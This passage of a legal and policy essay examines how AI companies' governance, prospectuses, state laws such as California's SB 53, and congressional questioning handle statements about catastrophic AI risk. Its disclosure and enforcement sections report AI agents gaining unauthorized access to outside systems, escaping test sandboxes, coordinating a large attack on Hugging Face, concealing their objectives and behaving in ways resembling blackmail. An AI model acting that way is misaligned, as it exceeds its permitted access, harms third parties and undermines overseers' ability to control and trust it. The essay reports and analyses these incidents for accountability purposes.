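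The rule that safety decisions must ignore profit is the strictest of the conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a later review, called it the most important of 20 concessions. Where catastrophe is at stake, the rule replaces the three-way balance with a single consideration. But it is narrower than what it replaced. The 2025 letter pointed out that OpenAI's previous operating agreement put the mission above all else in every decision, while ordinary business decisions now fall under the usual balancing. The rule's reach therefore depends on what OpenAI classifies as a safety matter. Releasing a model surely is one. Doubling the budget for training the next model could be classified as a safety decision or a commercial one, depending on who sets the agenda.

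Even a director who ignores profit can choose a risky course. The mission includes the benefits of AGI, so a director may conclude in good faith that delaying a medical breakthrough would lead to more deaths than accepting a 1% chance of disaster.

California's memorandum also shows that a state official has the state's interests in mind. Its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California, and several of its opening paragraphs are about jobs and tax revenue. The 21 days' notice would give the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up.

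### People who can say no

Trustees and directors can act faster than courts and without proving a breach, but they may choose not to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Most of the Foundation's directors could also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as the second Foundation director without a vote on the company's board.

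Under OpenAI's internal rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then intervene. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used a much larger power when it fired Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An outside review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode didn't test the mission, but it did show that employees and investors can force a board to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make.

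At Anthropic the equivalent body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. By Ortutay's account of the filing, the Trust chooses three of the seven directors outright, though reporters often write that it chooses four. It nominates the fourth, who may hold the tie-breaking vote, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them elect the other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had seen no explicit rule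 that decisions about dangerous models must go to the board.

On paper, OpenAI's legal commitments look stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director and can stop a release, and the company's board must disregard profit on safety questions, while Anthropic's board need only weigh profit against other things. Axios nonetheless judged Anthropic's legal status a "bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation and thought some investors might pay less for the stock because of it. Anthropic's founders may well care more about the mission than OpenAI's directors do, but that depends on the people in charge, and the founders won't always run the company.

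### Whether vague words are worth having

The usual defense of such broad promises is that nobody can write precise rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI made this argument in its Charter, where it admitted that the timeline to AGI was uncertain and offered the document as a guide throughout AGI's development. In 2021 no one at Anthropic could have drafted a clause about a model too good at hacking to release, but a broad duty to develop AI responsibly covered the case when it came. Precise language also becomes outdated. The stop-and-assist pledge relies on AGI as an endpoint, and Euronews noted that Altman now plays the term down.

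Giving outsiders strict powers to enforce a mission can also backfire. Fortune (2026) described a paper that warns of a "Ben & Jerry's risk". In 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors at the ice cream company could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The paper argues that such guardians could hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended.

Broad wording can also help staff. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless can cite the company's purpose to a manager, which is easier than citing a personal conviction. OpenAI's mission, though vague, also gave two attorneys general their grounds for reviewing the restructuring. Without a charitable purpose in its certificate, OpenAI could have removed the nonprofit from control and answered only to its investors.

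The attorneys general used the mission to decide who controls OpenAI, but it would have helped them much less in deciding what OpenAI may build. Releasing a powerful model can be responsible development for the long-term benefit of humanity, and so can withholding it, racing China or pausing. The mission would rule out a plan to exterminate people, or a sale of the company to the highest bidder without regard for what the buyer would do, but it rules out very little that an AI company is tempted to do in its ordinary business. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly", and worried that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble might not ask how to measure it.

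Before the restructuring was complete, an article in Tech Policy Press proposed that OpenAI use the new company's certificate to explain what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. A certificate is public, and a company can't quietly edit it the way it edits a web page. A short clause could, for instance, commit a company never to release or keep training a system if its board puts the chance that the system causes human extinction above one in 10,000, and specify that "human" means biological people. That threshold might be wrong, and directors could still fool themselves about the odds. But they would have to write down an estimate before each release, which is most of what critics have been asking AI leaders to disclose.

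## When a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is unlawful

Securities law required Anthropic's directors to describe the danger of their products, though the company's certificate of incorporation does not require them to estimate it. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, the main part of Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must include risk factors, meaning the main things that could hurt the business. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026.

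### What Anthropic told investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic on concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run them with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic wrote that these concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers," as well as by regulators and others.

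The sentence gives no probability or date, and it attributes the worry to unnamed people. Amodei had been giving interviewers figures of 10% to 25% for three years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cited those figures alongside the warning and found the warning unsurprising from a company that had talked about the danger so often.

Anthropic was more specific about what had already gone wrong. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One found a password, took over an administrator's account, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Nolan reported that the models had also become better at concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned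 they are "may decline as a result". The company doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete". It had named a lack of appropriate safeguards as the condition for existential risk, so an investor who reads the two passages together gets a much starker warning than either gives alone.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Musk's SpaceX. Mills counted 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. Length is a poor measure of candor. SpaceX's shorter list doesn't mean that Musk, its chief executive, thinks AI is safe, since he has put the chance of annihilation as high as 20%. Lawyers also add warnings freely because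 an extra one does no harm and may defeat a lawsuit, and Mowshowitz found much of Anthropic's text repetitive.

Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid" and thought no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, to sound like a normal company. Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, and Mowshowitz with what its own people say. Both comparisons are fair. Hubinger had written in September that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. The closest statement in the passages reporters quoted is a warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic was open about something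 just as important, that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, the process that worried Hubinger.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted in September that Anthropic's IPO filing would present extinction as a risk to the company's reputation and a source of regulatory and legal risk, which was largely right. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observed that the filing describes the harms as harm to Anthropic, and proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the harm to everyone else. A prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, and people who don't buy any can't sue over it.

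### What makes a prospectus false

US securities law lets a company sell shares in a business that might kill everyone, as long as it describes the danger honestly. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they reached the public markets. Three weeks later, investors paid $81 billion for 980 million Anthropic shares, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

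Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defenses, but its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

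Interviews and speeches usually fall under a different rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud in any purchase or sale of shares. Investors suing under this rule must prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. Shareholders would lose everything in an extinction, so even a small probability of one might be material.

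### An executive who says 25% and signs "could"

Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer there is a 25% chance that the company's technology will cause a catastrophe. A year later, the same person signs a prospectus stating only that the technology "could" cause catastrophic harm. The share price falls, and buyers sue.

An argument that "could" is false would fail, because the word is accurate whether the risk is 25% or one in a million.

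The buyers would do better to argue that the statement is a half-truth, because it suggests a remote possibility when the executive who signed it believed the chance was 25%. Courts have some sympathy for this argument. In 1996 a federal judge in New York wrote that a warning does not protect someone who tells a hiking companion that there may be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. But the judge was describing a near-certain danger, not a 25% chance. The SEC's rules require companies to disclose material risks, but not the probability of each. And the executive had already given the number in a public interview, so the buyers would struggle to show that the company had hidden it. Their case would be much stronger if the 25% had appeared only in a private email.

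#### Opinions

A p(doom) is an opinion, and the leading case on opinions in a prospectus is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still be unlawful if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false fact. It can also be unlawful if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if its own lawyers have advised the opposite. It needn't disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's.

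*Omnicare* is little help to buyers suing over the word "could", which hardly expresses an opinion. It would help them a great deal if the prospectus had read, "We believe the risk of catastrophe is remote," because the interview would then be evidence that the executive didn't believe it. Even if the executive had sincerely lowered their estimate to 1% by the time of signing, the company might still be liable for omitting that its own safety team had studied the question and put the risk at 25%.

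This explains why Anthropic's lawyers might have wanted the words "within our organization". State of AI had pointed out that if the company described the danger as its staff did, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a damaging document, and if it played the danger down, the head of its alignment science team would be on record contradicting it. Anthropic mostly avoided both problems by telling investors that insiders are worried without committing the company to a view. But a buyer who knew nothing about Anthropic might imagine a few nervous engineers rather than the chief executive. That is probably the best argument that the sentence misleads, though a court might not accept it because Amodei's interviews are so well known.

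#### Puffery

Courts dismiss claims based on puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Anthropic's founders describe the company in the prospectus as "a deeply values-driven organization", as Ortutay reported, and a judge would almost certainly consider this puffery. If the executive in the example had added "we take safety extremely seriously", buyers couldn't win by arguing that nobody who saw a 25% risk and kept building could be serious about safety. But they could win if the executive had falsely said "outside testers clear every model before we release it".

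Some statements fall in between. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, Amodei said the company would pace its training and deployment of AI, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as committing Anthropic to little unilateral slowing. An investor who thought the pledge and the prospectus conflicted would have to show that Amodei knew the pledge was false, but the pledge lets Anthropic decide when it is confident.

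#### Warnings about what has already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors that other companies could misuse its users' data, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, already had. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the matter. In 2023 a federal appeals court in San Francisco let shareholders sue over similar warnings. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without ruling on the question.

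The executive's "could" passes this test for extinction because extinction has not happened, and a 25% belief about the future does not make it a past event. But if the company's AI agents had already broken out of a test and attacked outsiders, it would be risky for the company to write that they "could" do so. Anthropic avoided this problem by writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

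#### Forecasts

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts. A listed company isn't liable to private plaintiffs for a prediction that it labels as one and accompanies with meaningful warnings, or that it doesn't know to be false. The protection excludes initial public offerings. Courts have their own, narrower doctrine for those offerings, under which specific warnings can shield a company from liability for a forecast. But a company still takes a bigger legal risk by putting a number in its first prospectus than by giving the same number on a conference call a year later. The executive's lawyers would therefore have advised leaving the 25% out of the prospectus, where investors most needed it.

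The timing of the interview would also matter, because the law restricts what a company may say publicly while it is selling shares. In 2004 Google added the text of a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine had published it during the offering. If the executive had said 25% during an offering, the number might have ended up in the prospectus.

#### Damages

Buyers who prove that a statement was misleading can recover only the losses it caused. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If a company had sold the same number at that price, and they fell to $60 when an email revealed an executive's hidden 25% estimate of the risk of extinction, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. The company could subtract any part of the fall that it proved had another cause, such as a general slump in technology stocks. Securities law can punish an executive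 for hiding a belief about catastrophe only when a lesser harm occurs, such as a fall in the share price, because no one could sue after extinction.

### California's rule on false statements

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects the public as well as investors. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firms Mayer Brown (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explain that these companies may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not mislead anyone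 about whether they do. These prohibitions do not apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

The California Assembly (2025) gives the definition of catastrophic risk in its analysis of the bill. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

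- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, as the California Assembly notes among the exclusions.

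This definition clearly covers human extinction caused by an escaped AI system, but not the gradual replacement of people over two centuries, because no single incident causes it. The rule also doesn't cover what leaders want. For example, a successionist who runs an AI company can claim to be devoted to humanity without making any statement about catastrophic risk.

Suppose the executive who gave a 25% chance of catastrophe runs a company that has rated the risk from its newest model as low in a published report. Both statements can be true, since the interview was about AI that doesn't exist yet. Hubinger took this position about Anthropic. California's rule covers risk from a developer's own frontier models, so it may not cover an estimate for AI in general. Altman's answer of "very low" to a question about AI wiping out humanity might be outside the rule for the same reason. It is also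 unclear when a chief executive's personal opinion counts as a statement by the company.

The rule would apply much more clearly if the executive said that the company's models had never escaped from a test even though its safety team had a list of ten escapes. It could also apply to a leader who sincerely says a model is safe without having tested it. The exemption requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith, and that statement may not be reasonable.

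### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and these can reach $1 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of this size matters mainly because the case embarrasses the company and makes documents public.

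In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI classed as a high cybersecurity risk, without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue, so a watchdog can only complain.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as reported in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The attack lasted about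 two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, they show that the easiest statements to punish are those about a company's current conduct. OpenAI's assurances described what it was doing at the time, so a court can check them against the company's own logs, which it could not do for an estimate that the chance of extinction is 2% or 20%.

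Bonta sued the company and its foundation. In a separate case about harm to users, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Altman personally liable under the state's deceptive practices law. Chief executives may choose their words more carefully if they, rather than their companies, would have to pay.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office said the state's attorney general could sue developers for making false statements or failing to submit reports.

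Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could do more than larger fines to keep companies honest, because a ban on false statements doesn't deter a company that expects to get away with them. If a company thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught in a lie that carries a $1 million fine, its expected fine is $50,000. An auditor who raises that chance to 60% raises the expected fine to $600,000.

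| Law | Whose statements | What a plaintiff must show | Who can sue | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | The company, its directors, executives who signed, and the banks | The prospectus was materially false or misleading | People who bought the shares | The fall from the offering price |
| Rule 10b-5 | Anyone who misleads investors | The same for any statement, plus intent or recklessness | Investors and the SEC | Investors' losses; fines |
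| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | False statements or missing reports | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California's unfair competition law | Any business | A practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Court orders; up to $2,500 per violation if a prosecutor sues |

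### Leaders' warnings as evidence

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted. Seventeen days later, on November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

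The groups agree with the leaders' warnings about the danger rather than accusing them of lying. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote the warnings and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that companies break the law by continuing when they know their products might kill everyone and have no realistic plan to prevent it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence.

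Leaders' statements are useful to the plaintiffs because courts normally exclude secondhand statements but make an exception for those of the opposing side. A company would also struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable after its chief executive had publicly predicted it. The groups quote Amodei's 25% figure, Altman's remark about the end of the world, and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also cite a passage about the insurance industry from Anthropic's amended prospectus, which they used two days after it was filed. Anthropic had included the passage to protect itself from shareholders.

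Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than the groups suggest. The groups write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to the death of every human being, but Amodei's 25% figure was not specifically for extinction, and Altman may have been joking.

The case faces bigger obstacles. To sue under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice, which may help the nonprofits. They must still persuade a judge to halt a major industry when neither Congress nor the state legislature has done so. A judge could accept every quotation as sincere and still rule that legislators should decide the question. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response.

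Saying little about catastrophic risk didn't protect Meta from being sued, at least in this case. Zuckerberg has warned about catastrophe far less than Amodei, and the groups that sued could find little from him beyond an acknowledgment that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns".

### More truthful or more guarded

Suits by investors punish a company for making the danger sound too small, while suits like Public Citizen's punish it for admitting that the danger is large. Together they make vagueness attractive. Suppose a leader privately puts the risk at 20% and expects these legal costs, in millions of dollars:

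| Public statement | From investors who say the company hid the danger | From people who quote the warning against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is remote" | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| "I think it's 20%" | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| "It could happen" | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Saying "it could happen" costs the least. A leader who puts the risk at 2% might face lower costs for calling it remote, say 12, but saying "it could happen" would still cost less. Both leaders would then use the same words, and the threat of lawsuits would have deprived listeners of the information they wanted.

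Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern for beliefs but not for events. The company reduced its leaders' fears to a conditional sentence about what unnamed people had said, yet it reported break-ins, failed safeguards and behavior resembling blackmail as things that had happened. Securities law treats the two differently because a company is more likely to be caught concealing an event than an opinion. Anthropic had already announced some of the break-ins, so liability doesn't fully explain its openness about events. But liability does seem to make companies more open about what has happened and less open about what they expect.

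SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and assessments, so they can't respond to its rule against misleading statements by staying silent altogether. They must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes. The common objection that the rule teaches companies to make no statements is plausible for interviews, which are voluntary. But the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a leader who gives an honest estimate with reasons. A cautious lawyer may still advise against giving one, because the leader would have to prove in court that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

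Liability can also discourage companies from estimating the risk. If a board never asks its safety team for a probability, the company has no estimate to hide and no email that contradicts its prospectus. *Omnicare* limits this incentive a little, because investors expect a company to have made some inquiry before it states a confident opinion, but a company can avoid that expectation by stating no opinion.

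So far, AI leaders have continued to speak publicly about catastrophic risk. Altman and Brockman published their statement on human control two weeks after California sued OpenAI, and Christiano gave his coin-flip estimate that same month. But Altman and Brockman gave no number, and Christiano was already giving such estimates before he joined OpenAI's board.

Legislators could reduce the legal risk of speaking honestly. Many American states already stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence of fault, so that doctors feel free to speak after something goes wrong. A similar law could stop plaintiffs from using a leader's good-faith estimate of catastrophic risk to prove liability, while leaving the leader liable for an estimate that private records contradict. But plaintiffs could then no longer use some of Public Citizen's best quotations as evidence, and a company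 that knowingly took a 25% risk would find it easier to defend itself.

The law already covers the more extreme forms of the conduct that Coxon alleged. An executive who tells investors that the risk is remote, and tells colleagues the same week that it is 25%, has given investors an opinion the executive doesn't hold. In a prospectus, that is an untrue statement under *Omnicare*. Anywhere else investors rely on, it may be fraud under Rule 10b-5. To win, investors would need evidence of the private remark, but they would usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before a court let them seek it.

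## Compelling leaders to answer, and protecting insiders who speak

Investors need evidence before a court will let them question an executive. Congress can simply ask, and in May 2023 a senator did.

### A true answer to half a question

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, shows that Senator Blumenthal learned so little from Altman because he suggested an answer before asking his question. He quoted Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity, said "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and called job losses his own biggest nightmare. He then asked Altman "what your biggest nightmare is and whether you share that concern".

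Altman answered the easier of the two questions, the one about jobs. He expected a significant effect that would be hard to predict, and believed future jobs would be better. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a tool good at tasks rather than whole jobs. This may all have been true, but the line Blumenthal had quoted was about human survival, and Altman, who wrote it, did not correct him.

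Gary Marcus, another witness, doubted that Altman's worst fear was unemployment and pointed out that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to answer, and Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". That answer was broad enough to cover both a banking crisis and human extinction. Blumenthal thanked him for setting an example to the industry and gave the floor to the next senator.

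Altman had sworn an oath, but perjury law punishes false answers, not evasive ones. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, because it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again.

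In another exchange at the same hearing, a follow-up question drew a clearer answer. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Altman would pause development for six months. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, a claim an investigator could have checked. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to pause, "but we don't see that yet". Hawley asked, "You don't see what yet?" Altman replied that OpenAI saw nothing that would make it too dangerous even to train the next model. Blumenthal could have asked just as bluntly whether "significant harm" included human extinction.

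Altman's later answers have varied. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he and three other executives urged a hands-off approach to AI (Lima-Strong, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, 2025). Mowshowitz complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman had acted as if the technology had no major downside. Altman later reaffirmed the 2015 line, then called the chance of AI wiping out humanity "very low". In September 2026, when an interviewer asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could estimate that, but he called the risk "unacceptable" (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026).

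If a leader refuses to give a number, a questioner can ask for a comparison instead, such as whether the risk is greater than one in a thousand, or greater than an American's chance of dying in a road accident this year (roughly one in 8,000). Someone who calls a risk "very low" must have a rough size in mind and should be able to answer at least one of these questions.

### Twenty-three questions and no subpoena

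After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 29 House Democrats sent Altman 23 numbered questions. In the letter, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published on August 10, they asked when the agents had first reached the internet, how often OpenAI's models had exceeded their authority in the past year, and whether any had left instructions to help later models escape control. They also asked what OpenAI still did not know.

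An investigator could check the answers to most of these questions. None is about how likely Altman thinks a catastrophe is, or whether he wants humans to remain in charge. The closest is whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI without first having safeguards against a repeat of the incident.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late, and referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post and several technical reports, including one by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In a second letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), Greg Casar called the reply "insufficient" and listed nine points it had left open. OpenAI had said nothing about whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI. Anthropic did not fully answer most of the questions in its own letter either, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security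 Lapses* (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Casar gave both companies until September 15.

Casar learned from reports OpenAI cited in the correspondence that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and some 700 had joined the attack, making it far larger than OpenAI had first suggested. But OpenAI had decided what the investigators could see. They had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had first breached OpenAI's internet boundary in May.

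Casar and his colleagues could not force anyone to say more. In a separate letter, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, explained that members of the minority party cannot convene hearings or issue subpoenas. Those powers belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation.

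Some Republicans wanted answers too. Andy Ogles, who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). But company representatives usually give briefings in private and without an oath. After Coxon resigned, Representative Anna Paulina Luna called on Johnson to hold a special session on AI, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

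Executives can also decline an invitation to testify. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), told a hearing that she had invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had denied there was evidence that his chips were being diverted to China. "But he will not show up here to repeat those claims under oath," she said. A committee with a majority behind it can compel testimony by subpoena. In November 2023 senators from both parties subpoenaed the chief executives of Discord, Snap and X to testify about protecting children online, The Associated Press (2023) reported, and all three appeared two months later.

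After their victory in the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will hold subpoena power from January 2027 as committee chairs in any chamber they control. A witness who defies a congressional subpoena can go to jail for up to a year, but only if the Justice Department prosecutes. The department answers to a president who has called the extinction warnings a "sick conspiracy".

Lawyers can also question AI leaders under oath at a trial, but only about matters relevant to the case. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge warned lawyers early on not to go into broader concerns about AI, according to ABC News. She also barred Stuart Russell, an AI scientist due to testify as an expert, from giving his opinion on the likelihood of a catastrophe or extinction, The Mendocino Voice reported. A congressional committee can ask much broader questions because it needs only a legitimate legislative purpose.

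### What an oath adds

Under federal law, a witness commits perjury by willfully stating under oath something important "which he does not believe to be true". The maximum sentence is five years. In principle, a leader who swears that the risk of extinction is 1% while believing it is 20% has committed perjury.

Lying in an official congressional investigation is a crime even when the speaker is not under oath. In 2018 Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty to making false statements to Congress in a written submission. OpenAI's reply to Casar probably falls outside that law, because he wrote to the company with colleagues rather than on behalf of a committee.

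It is very hard to prove that someone did not hold a belief they swore to, because a company's files can show what its researchers concluded without showing what its chief executive believed. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Documents later showed that people inside the industry had thought otherwise for decades. In 1963 a senior lawyer at one of the companies had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The Justice Department investigated the seven men for perjury but never charged them.

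The testimony still did the tobacco industry lasting damage, because it tied seven named people to a position that soon looked absurd. AI leaders would risk less by testifying, since scientists have not settled the chance of extinction as they have settled whether nicotine is addictive. If a leader writes "20%" to a colleague in March and says 5% under oath in June, prosecutors would have to prove that the leader had not changed their mind.

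Committee members could avoid much of this difficulty by asking what leaders have said and read:

- In the past year, have you told anyone that the chance of human extinction from AI is above 10%?
- Has anyone at your company given you a written estimate of that chance, and what was the highest figure?
- Has your board discussed what would make the company stop, and what did it decide?

A single email could show that a "no" to the first question was false. These questions would also test Coxon's claim about what executives say in private. A witness could say "I don't recall", but that would be hard to believe about a conversation from the previous week.

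### Whether a law could demand a number

The First Amendment makes it difficult for a statute to require every AI leader to publish a p(doom), though legislators might prefer that to waiting for a hearing. When the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory flag salute in schools in 1943, it held that officials may not force citizens "to confess by word or act their faith" in a matter of opinion.

Businesses have less protection when they describe what they sell. In *Zauderer* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, in that case preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome.

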